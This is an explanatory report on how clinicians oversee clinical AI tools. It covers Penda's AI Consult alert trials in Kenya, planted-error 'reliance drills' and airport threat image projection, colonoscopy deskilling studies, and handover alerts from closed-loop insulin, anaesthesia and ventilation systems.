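- a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore;
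- a red pop-up for a serious concern, which she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can leave her decision unchanged.

This is a looser kind of disagreement alert than Vara's, because the AI critiques the clinician's work without first making its own diagnosis. Its only input is what the clinician has written, which includes her diagnosis, so its output may be biased towards that diagnosis, as GPT-4's seemed to be in the Everett trial.

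### How Penda adjusted the alerts

Penda set the threshold through written instructions to the model, which define each colour and give examples. The team rewrote these instructions after watching clinicians use the tool. A missing temperature or pulse should trigger a red alert, because clinicians need those measurements to choose tests. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts. Many of these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule.

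Timing mattered as much as the threshold. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could set off the next, which trapped clinicians in a series of pop-ups. The green tick was a late addition. Without it, clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

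Even so, red alerts were far more common than Vara's alerts. At the start of the first study, at least one of the AI's initial responses was red in 45% of visits. Waiting until the clinician has decided reduces interruptions only if the AI usually accepts the decision.

### The first study and the alerts left in red

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, in a study covering 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from a random sample of visits. The reductions below are for the main period, from March onward. The error rates are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

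| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These results are promising, but the physicians were rating notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

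The alerts initially had little effect. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one serious alert unresolved, or "left in red". The rate was about the same for clinicians without the tool, for whom the software silently logged the alerts it would have shown. Some clinicians ignored the alerts, and others may not have seen them, because the system was slow and red alerts didn't appear reliably. One infant with low oxygen died during this period after the AI generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

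Penda cut the response time to under three seconds. It also appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% but stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 12.7% in the main period.

Clinicians did not act on a mandatory pop-up until managers also pressed them to. But clinicians can raise their score in the ranking by adding a sentence to the notes that meets the AI's criteria, without doing anything more for the patient.

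### Errors behind a green tick

The first study also gives a rough measure of the errors that clinicians and AI share. Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour that the AI gave, or would have given, in each category:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
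| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, the colours helped indicate whether the clinician had made a mistake, though the physicians still found a diagnostic error in one in five visits where the AI flagged no problem with the diagnosis. For tests, clinicians were as likely to have made a mistake when they saw a green tick as when they saw a red alert.

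Because the physicians' ratings are inconsistent, some of these may not be real errors, but the figures are high enough that a clinician can't safely treat the green tick as approval.

### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients recover better when clinicians use the same tool, AI Consult 2.0. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

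The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

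WEMU describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. Adjusting for this imbalance is reasonable, but the evidence for a benefit is weak because it appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance.

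The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). There was no significant difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly.

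An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so poor uptake may explain part of the disappointing result.

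The control group may also have been unusually well prepared. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some of its clinicians had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, that would have reduced the difference between the groups.

### Do clinicians rely on the safety net?

A clinician who knows that software will catch her mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Suppose she finds 80 of 100 problems on her own. The software alerts her to half of the 20 she misses, and she accepts half of those alerts, much as the radiologists did in PRAIM. That brings the total to 85. But if she becomes less careful and finds only 73 at first, the same alerts bring the total to just under 80, and the benefit has gone. (The loss might be smaller in practice, because the AI may be better at catching careless mistakes than difficult ones.)

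The Penda data suggest the opposite. Over the first study, the share of visits in which at least one of the AI's initial responses was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians were learning to avoid common errors before any alert appeared. Changes to the AI's instructions can't easily explain the decline, because the software was also running silently for the other group.

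But this measures clinicians' first judgements by the AI's own standard. Clinicians may have become better at medicine, or better at writing notes that the AI would accept, which would fit with their notes becoming longer. The study lasted 11 weeks and did not measure how clinicians performed once the tool was removed. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could still erode clinicians' skills.

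For radiologists, there is even less evidence. In PRAIM, radiologists first judged 56% of the examinations above the safety net's threshold to be normal, which triggered the alert. If that share rose over time while the AI and the mix of patients stayed the same, it would suggest that radiologists were reading less carefully. Eisemann and colleagues give only one figure for the whole study, and note that radiologists were still learning to use the system and might behave differently once they were used to it. Any clinic with such a system could track the share each month, since the software already records how many examinations exceed the threshold and how many trigger the alert.

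## Planted test cases and periods without AI

A clinic can test whether its staff still catch the AI's errors by planting some. It could instead wait for real errors, but these are rare and may come to light months later or never. Because a planted case has a known answer, the software can tell the clinician at once whether she got it right. A planted case also tests whether she notices mistakes, while a timed attention check only tests whether she responds to a prompt. Planted cases might also make her better at noticing mistakes, because people find a larger share of targets when there are more of them.

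### Why people miss rare errors

The rarer a target is, the more likely people are to miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, a literature review and survey, reports that in simple visual searches people detect only about 70% of targets when 1% of images contain one.

One reason is that experience changes what people treat as suspicious. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 80% of scans with a tumour and 5% of scans without one (illustrative figures). If half of all patients have a tumour, a shadow means a tumour 94% of the time, but if only one patient in 200 has a tumour, that falls to 7%. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of harmless shadows will start to dismiss them. She will usually be right, but she will miss some tumours.

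Telling her to be more careful may not help, since she isn't being careless. In a 2010 paper that the review quotes, Lau and Huang concluded that stricter instructions are probably futile, and that the only effective method is to scatter fake targets at random through the work so that people get used to finding them.

According to the review, the prevalence effect seems to cause problems for radiologists only when fewer than 1% of cases contain the target, though there is little research on this. Breast screening is below that level, with about six cancers per 1,000 women in the German study. The error rate of an AI that is wrong once in 200 answers is also below 1%. But the experiments were about objects in images, so they don't show that people miss rare AI errors for the same reason, though this is plausible.

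If an AI makes five errors in 1,000 cases, adding about 15 planted errors raises the share of cases with an error to 2%. The planted errors create extra work, and if they also make the clinician quicker to suspect an error, she will probably reject more of the AI's correct answers. A false alarm in a hospital can lead to a biopsy, which is more serious than the bag search that follows one at an airport.

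### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has used planted cases for years, in a system called threat image projection. It works like this:

1. The software takes a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener examines the image, not knowing that the threat is fictional, and decides whether the bag is safe.
3. The system immediately tells the screener whether they detected or missed the planted threat.
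4. The system records the answer, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, which is the share of planted threats they found.

At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take remedial training and pass an image test before they resume screening.

According to the review, the method improves the detection of real weapons. Researchers at a Swiss university who have studied projection in detail cite earlier work for the same claim, but they did not compare screeners with and without it. An airport could hardly make this comparison without covert tests, because real weapons are so rare. Screeners at the airport they studied found 88% of planted threats, but that doesn't show what share of real ones they would find.

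The method also depends on realistic images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images from a European airport. They judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Some images had both problems, and about two-thirds had neither.

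Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 other screeners and the same images. Threats lying at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were slightly easier to find. Without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

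The choice of bags mattered more. The software often put threats into nearly empty bags or trays, where they were easy to see, but a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. When the researchers left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Planted AI errors could likewise inflate clinicians' scores if they are more obvious than the AI's real errors. A hospital could reduce this problem by planting mistakes the AI has made before.

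### Fictional patients in radiology

The equivalent in radiology is a fictional patient, whose scan appears in the radiologist's list among the real ones. The review's researchers asked radiologists what they thought of this, in a survey that went to all 1,503 members of the Association of University Radiologists. Of the 153 who replied, 44% disagreed that it was a good idea, 31% agreed and 25% were neutral. Only 4% strongly agreed. The most common concerns were practical and legal:

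| Possible barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Time away from clinical work | 89% |
| Confusion when trying to call in an abnormal result | 84% |
| Fear of liability in court | 72% |
| Fear of disciplinary action | 67% |
| Distraction from wondering which patients are real | 63% |
| Feeling upset or patronised | 58% |

The survey had a response rate of 10%, and most respondents were academic radiologists, so it shows what the objections are more reliably than how many radiologists hold them. The respondents' choice of test cases was a little odd, because 87% would include cases of typical difficulty but only 27% would include rare diseases, which are the ones the prevalence effect makes people miss. More respondents wanted to explore limits on cases per shift (58%) than supported fictional patients.

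### Planting AI errors

A hospital can test how well clinicians oversee AI by planting errors in the AI's answers instead of inventing patients. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They call it a "reliance drill" and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

Their medical example uses a task that Biro and colleagues simulated, in which doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients. In about one of every 1,000 emails, the software would instruct the language model to include a small but medically important mistake. A doctor who spots and reports the mistake would pass the drill. If she tries to send the email, the system would block it and immediately show her the mistake.

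Plausible mistakes for planted test cases are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an exam question about a woman with a widely split second heart sound, a sign of a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. When they told the model to mislead the user, it attributed the sound to a narrowed heart valve and gave a plausible explanation.

One drill in 1,000 emails is too few to counter the prevalence effect. If the AI already makes five errors per 1,000, the drill raises the total to six. A doctor who handles 20 emails a day would see one drill about every 50 working days. That might remind her that errors happen, but it would take years to score her reliably.

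Failing a drill also doesn't prove that a doctor relies too much on AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who doesn't know what a split heart sound means would have got the question wrong without AI too. To tell over-reliance from a gap in knowledge, the hospital needs to know how she does on similar cases without AI.

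Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment but present no trial results. At least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback. If the drills work, the third group should follow bad advice less often than the second. If the third group scores lower overall than the second, the drills have probably made the students reject good advice too. The Lahore trials also used planted AI errors, but to measure how physicians responded to bad advice, not whether such errors keep people alert.

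### Hazards and safeguards

The most serious risk is that a planted finding, such as a tumour, enters a real patient's record and another doctor acts on it. The software therefore has to intercept the case before anything leaves the system, as in the email example, where doctors can't send anything during a drill. Hunter and colleagues also want investigators to check for harm after each drill and correct any they find. Using fictional patients keeps the error out of real records, but a radiologist may still phone a ward about an emergency that doesn't exist, so the software should reveal the test before she calls.

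Planted cases can also delay real ones. Fifteen fictional patients per 1,000 real ones would add about 1.5% to the workload. That is a small increase on average, but the delay could matter if a planted case appears while a stroke patient is waiting. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills, or having a manager schedule them away from emergencies. They would run a drill only in a training environment if nobody could be sure of stopping the planted error in time. Training environments are safer but less realistic, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested.

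Clinicians who have been caught out by a planted case may reject good AI advice or feel anxious about being tricked. Some may switch to AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues propose a debriefing after each drill to explain that the AI is often useful but sometimes wrong. They don't discuss the danger that a clinician may mistake a real emergency for a test. Staff should know that planted cases exist, and that they must treat every case as real until the software identifies it as a test.

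Using scores to discipline staff is harder to deal with, because airports already do it and hospital managers may want to do the same. In the radiology survey, 97% of respondents thought the radiologist should receive the results, 57% would include a radiology supervisor, and only 6% would include a supervisor from outside radiology. When asked how a result should be followed up, 76% chose an immediate acknowledgement and 7% chose a lesson and a test.

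Hunter and colleagues would start with a simple warning, then use a training course only if the problem continues. They would look for a fault in the system if many people fail and, in an extreme case, remove the AI. That seems right, since a hospital can learn little about any one doctor from a drill that half the department fails. The hospital could also keep individual scores private, at least until each doctor has seen enough planted cases for the score to be reliable.

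### The Polish colonoscopy study

Planted errors test clinicians while they are using AI. A hospital may also want to know how well clinicians perform without it, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps (growths in the bowel) on the screen during the examination. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

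The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

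This was an observational study, and it had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Sánchez lists other possible explanations for the fall, including changes over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The second period did have more men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but the median age also fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it.

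The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). They used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, so the result may still reflect some of the effect of age.

It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). Advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a difference, but there is no sign in these figures that doctors were overlooking them.

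van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response, offered a less alarming interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

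### Later colonoscopy studies

The largest follow-up so far found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
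| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 |
| When doctors worked without AI again | On days between those with AI | After the AI had been removed |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a meaningful loss.

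Both results may be right. The Norwegian study left out the smallest polyps, and its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The timing also differed, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. They also point to an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's box may search less actively the day after using it, even if they haven't lost the skill.

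Two other studies are reassuring, but their evidence is weaker. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, although Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may have improved over such a long period for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but it covered only six doctors.

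### Unannounced breaks and minimum unaided practice

In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues argue that medicine should prepare for skill loss before it becomes a problem, as aviation eventually did. The group includes eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights in good weather or when the workload is low, and EU rules require 48 hours of simulator training every three years.

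Their article proposes two kinds of periods without AI. The first is a minimum amount of unaided practice, which would keep clinicians' skills up and give the hospital a baseline. If a clinician's unaided results decline over time, her skills may be slipping. The second is a "surprise break" in places where AI has become routine, to test whether staff can work safely without it. They would follow the break with a structured discussion of decisions made with AI.

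The article presents no trial results and doesn't specify how long a break should last or how many unaided cases are enough. For trainees, it suggests delaying access to AI until they have the basic skills, since they can't retain skills they never learned.

Periods without AI can also harm patients if the AI is good. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that turned the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. The true number may be much lower, because many observational studies have found no such benefit.

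With scans, a hospital can largely avoid this drawback by using the required-action prompt that makes the radiologist record her own findings before she sees the AI's. She gets practice, and the patient still benefits from the AI. This is harder in colonoscopy, because if the AI shows its findings only after the doctor has looked, she may have to go back to find what she missed.

### Attention and skill are different goals

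Clinicians can miss a small tumour through inattention or lack of skill. A radiologist may be able to recognise the tumour but have stopped checking what the AI leaves unmarked, while a trainee may study every image closely but never have learned what such a tumour looks like.

Ong and colleagues describe an aviation accident that shows why pilots need to notice a problem as well as know how to correct it by hand. In 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines flight to San Francisco relied on an automatic system to control their speed, without realising that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

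Planted errors and periods without AI can help a hospital tell the two problems apart, provided that the cases are similar in difficulty. The figures here are illustrative:

| Errors caught in planted AI answers | Similar cases diagnosed correctly without AI | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 90% | None apparent |
| 60% | 90% | Too little checking of the AI |
| 60% | 62% | Lack of skill |

The clinician in the second row would gain little from more days without AI, because she already does well when she knows that nobody else is looking at the case. She needs practice at catching errors while the AI is on. The clinician in the third row needs teaching and unaided practice. More planted errors would mainly confirm what the hospital already knows.

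## Alerts that hand control back during automated treatment

A handover alert calls a clinician to take over when an automated treatment system reaches its limits. A pump that adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes keeps acting while nobody is watching, and every dose changes the patient's condition. A radiologist who doubts an AI's answer can reopen the unchanged scan, but a nurse called to the pump after being busy with someone else has to work out what has happened and choose a dose herself.

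In a physiologic closed-loop system, a sensor takes a measurement from the body, such as blood sugar, an algorithm compares it with a target, and a pump or other device adjusts the treatment to bring the two closer. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that clinicians who interact less with the patient and the device may not fully understand the state of either. That makes it harder for them to step in.

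How long a clinician has to take over depends on the treatment. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019) raises concern about interrupted infusions of drugs with a short half-life, which the body clears quickly. If an infusion that supports a patient's blood pressure stops, the pressure can fall within minutes. High blood sugar usually causes harm more slowly.

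### The York infusion pump

In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) analysed a handover from an imagined insulin pump. They rated automation from 0 to 5, on a scale based on one for cars. The imagined pump is at level 5, while current smart pumps are at level 2 because they can check things like the drug and the patient's identity.

The researchers' example is a hypothetical insulin pump treating a 68-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pump measures blood sugar continuously through a device in a central vein, changes the insulin rate within programmed limits and gradually learns how the patient responds. To find out what could go wrong, the researchers mapped the work step by step with an anaesthetist, an intensive-care nurse and a pharmacist, and interviewed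 ten other clinicians. Because the pump is hypothetical, their analysis can identify problems but can't show how common those problems would be.

In the handover scenario, the patient's blood sugar does not respond enough to the insulin, and the pump predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar level. It places an alert in the electronic record and sounds an alarm, prompting the nurse to take over. She can then see the reason for the alert, the insulin the pump has given and its forecast. The designer has to decide when the pump should hand over, to whom, with what information and by what signal.

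### From the forecast to a safe manual dose

Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 11 millimoles per litre and rising by 3 an hour, although the pump is already giving insulin at its maximum rate. After the alert, the nurse needs five minutes to reach the bed, three to read the pump's history and forecast, five to confirm the blood sugar with a separate test, ten to agree a new dose with a doctor, and two to set the pump. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. The table compares an alert at the time of the forecast with one an hour later.

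| | Early alert | Late alert | Late alert without history or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump predicts loss of control | 0 min (11.0) | 0 min (11.0) | 0 min (11.0) |
| Alert starts | 0 min (11.0) | 60 min (14.0) | 60 min (14.0) |
| Nurse understands the situation | 8 min (11.4) | 68 min (14.4) | 83 min (15.2) |
| Manual dose starts | 25 min (12.3) | 85 min (15.3) | 100 min (16.0) |

*Blood sugar in brackets, in millimoles per litre.*

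In the last column, the nurse spends an extra 15 minutes working out what the pump has been doing. The blood sugar also keeps rising for a while after the manual dose starts, because insulin takes time to work.

The history matters for safety as well as speed. Blood sugar may be rising because the patient needs more insulin, or because a tube has come loose and isn't delivering it. If the nurse reconnects the tube but leaves the pump at its maximum rate, the patient could get far too much insulin. An alert that shows only "blood sugar high" gives the nurse no reason to check the tube first.

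Forecasts are less reliable further ahead, so if alerts came earlier, more of them would concern patients whose blood sugar was about to come down anyway. Sujan and colleagues recommend a "graceful handover", with trigger points that depend on the clinical situation and on what people can do in the time available. For example, the pump could show a quiet notice when it first predicts a problem and sound an alarm only if the forecast holds.

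An alert alone may not be enough for a patient whose blood sugar is falling. If the level is 6 mmol/L and falling by 4 mmol/L an hour, it will reach 4, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, in 30 minutes. If the nurse takes 25 minutes to respond, she will have five minutes left, and insulin already in the body will keep lowering the level after she stops the pump. The pump should therefore stop the insulin itself and alert her at the same time.

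After a handover, the nurse has to keep managing insulin beyond the first manual dose. A Medical Xpress article (2021) about research at Johns Hopkins describes manual dosing in which the nurse manages insulin every hour and has to look up the blood sugar in the patient's record, because the record and the pump are not connected. This adds to whatever she was already doing. The procedure may also depend on where she works, so an instruction to "resume the manual protocol" is useful only if her hospital has a clear one. *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units*, a survey of nurses, found differences in when they start insulin, how they measure blood sugar and how often they check it before it is stable.

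### Choosing the person and the signal

The nurse at the bedside can act fastest, but she may need a doctor to approve the new dose. Sujan and colleagues ask whether the pump should sound an alarm for the nurse or text doctors elsewhere. Alerting both would save time only if the nurse and the doctors knew what each other was doing.

The approval process can delay a handover. Clinicians in the project said nurses sometimes gave a drug before there was a written prescription and asked the doctor to supply one later. This broke the rules but avoided delaying care. The researchers imagined a pump that requires an electronic order but allows a manual override, then reminds the doctor to complete the order. Without the override, the pump might withhold a safe dose because the order is incomplete.

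An infusion pump can raise an alert in the electronic record only if the two are connected. According to Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to their records. Pagers and phones can reach a doctor in another part of the building but may lose their signal. A contributor to *Experts Debate International Alarm Standards* suggested that a pager could sound a technical alarm when reception becomes too weak. A doctor whose pager is working may still be busy with another emergency, so an unanswered handover alert also has to go to someone else.

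### What the standards require when automatic control ends

Two international standards are directly relevant to handover alerts. One of them, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarms in medical electrical equipment. Har-El's *Scope, object and related standards* explains that it sets alarm priorities by urgency, and the signals for each priority, so that a nurse can recognise an urgent alarm on any make of device. But BSI, the British standards body, notes that it does not specify which devices need alarms, what should trigger them or which priority each should have. The manufacturer of the York pump would therefore have to decide whether a predicted loss of control counts as an alarm condition, and how urgent it is.

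Once the manufacturer has classed an event as an alarm condition, the standard requires a visual signal. Har-El's *6.3.1 General* adds that the device must also use sound, speech, vibration or another signal if the risk assessment calls for it. The standard's example is equipment that nobody attends continuously, which should have a sound for high- and medium-priority alarms. An insulin pump in a busy ward fits that description, since a nurse in the next room can't see a message on its screen.

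IEC 60601-1-10 covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, including those based on neural networks. Its original edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), includes clauses on alarm systems and on logging the system's variables. It defines "fallback mode" as the state the system enters when the controller stops because of a detected fault. The York pump's sensor, software and motor could all be working while the patient's illness takes the blood sugar beyond the pump's control, so a designer who thinks only about faults could miss the handover that matters most.

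FDA uses the wider term "exit criteria" for the information a device gives the user when an automated mode is ending, such as the patient's condition or the dose delivered. Its guidance recommends that the screen show which mode the device is in and when that mode changes. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer can use another approach that meets the law.

The right fallback also depends on the treatment. A pump can usually stop insulin for a short time without much harm, but stopping an anaesthetic may wake the patient during surgery. Continuing at the last rate avoids that, but becomes riskier as the patient's needs change. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review of systems that control blood-pressure drugs, lists fail-safe behaviour when a component becomes unavailable as one of the things a sound system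 depends on. A good fallback gives the clinician more time, which may help more than a louder alarm.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia

In closed-loop anaesthesia, electrodes on the patient's head measure brain activity, and software adjusts the drugs that keep the patient unconscious. Handing control back to a clinician should be easier here than in intensive care, because an anaesthetist is normally present throughout the operation.

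Automation can keep measurements in range better than manual control. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a randomized trial, found that sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were adequate for 87% of the time with automation and 65% with manual dosing. In another randomized trial, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, anaesthesia was adequate for 80% of the time with automation and 74% with manual control. Neither result shows how well anaesthetists take over when control is handed back. But if automation does better than manual dosing, a system that hands back control at the first sign of uncertainty will sometimes leave the patient worse off.

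*Technical and clinical evaluation of a closed loop TIVA system* gives a rough idea of how often anaesthetists may need to take manual control. The study covered 93 patients at three Colombian hospitals, and in 4.2% of cases the anaesthetist switched to manual control, inhaled anaesthetics or both. If that rate held elsewhere, an anaesthetist with four such operations a day would switch about once every six working days, which is often enough to stay familiar with the task. The percentage doesn't show how many of these switches followed an alert, or how quickly the anaesthetist acted.

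One patient in the study remembered hearing sounds during the operation after a disconnected line cut off both anaesthetic drugs. A closed loop could make such a failure harder to spot. As the patient becomes less deeply unconscious, the software raises the dose, and the display shows a pump delivering more of the drug though none reaches the patient.

An alert based on the patient's response could catch a problem that a check of the pump's motor would miss. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends this approach for systems that give fluids to patients who have lost blood or become dehydrated. If the patient doesn't respond as expected, the system should alert the clinician to take over, much as a well-designed autopilot alerts a pilot. The disadvantage is that the patient goes without effective treatment until the problem becomes apparent.

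### Automated ventilation

Some ventilators adjust the oxygen they deliver using a pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. The FDA says these sensors can be less accurate when blood oxygen is low, which is when accuracy matters most. If the clip slips off, the ventilator may have no reading. It then has to hold its last setting, use another sensor or hand control back to the nurse. The nurse needs to know whether the patient has deteriorated or the sensor has only lost its signal.

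Eye tracking can show whether nurses are following what a ventilator does. *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* used it to compare how nurses with different levels of experience watched a closed-loop system. A nurse who looks at the right part of the screen is more likely to understand an alarm, but eye tracking can't show whether she would choose the right setting after taking over.

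### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery has produced much more data from daily life. The user is usually the patient or the parent of a child with diabetes, not a clinician. Patients know their condition well and have lived through the hours before the alert, but many handovers happen while they are at school, at work or asleep.

Most of these devices are hybrid systems, which adjust background insulin automatically but still need the user to enter doses for meals. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* dates the first commercial one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, to 2016. Automatic control came with a lot of work for users, who had to check the sensor against a finger-prick blood test every 12 hours and whenever the pump alerted them, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*.

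People often spent less time in automatic mode as the months went on. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started using a hybrid system. Their average time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 69% after three months and 63% after six. At 63%, a child would spend about 62 hours a week without automatic control. The percentages don't show whether the breaks were few and long or many and short, or whether the system handed back control or someone switched it off.

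*Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that 33% of adults stopped using the 670G within 12 months and 30% of children within six. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, the work of calibration and too many alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* also lists cost, supply problems, discomfort and disappointment with the results. Frequent requests for user action may drive people away from a system that was helping them, even if each request is safe.

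Newer systems require less work from their users. The 670G had one fixed blood sugar target and could only adjust background insulin, whereas its successor, the 780G, offers three targets and gives correction doses automatically, as *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* explains. These doses should handle some high readings that would otherwise need the user's attention.

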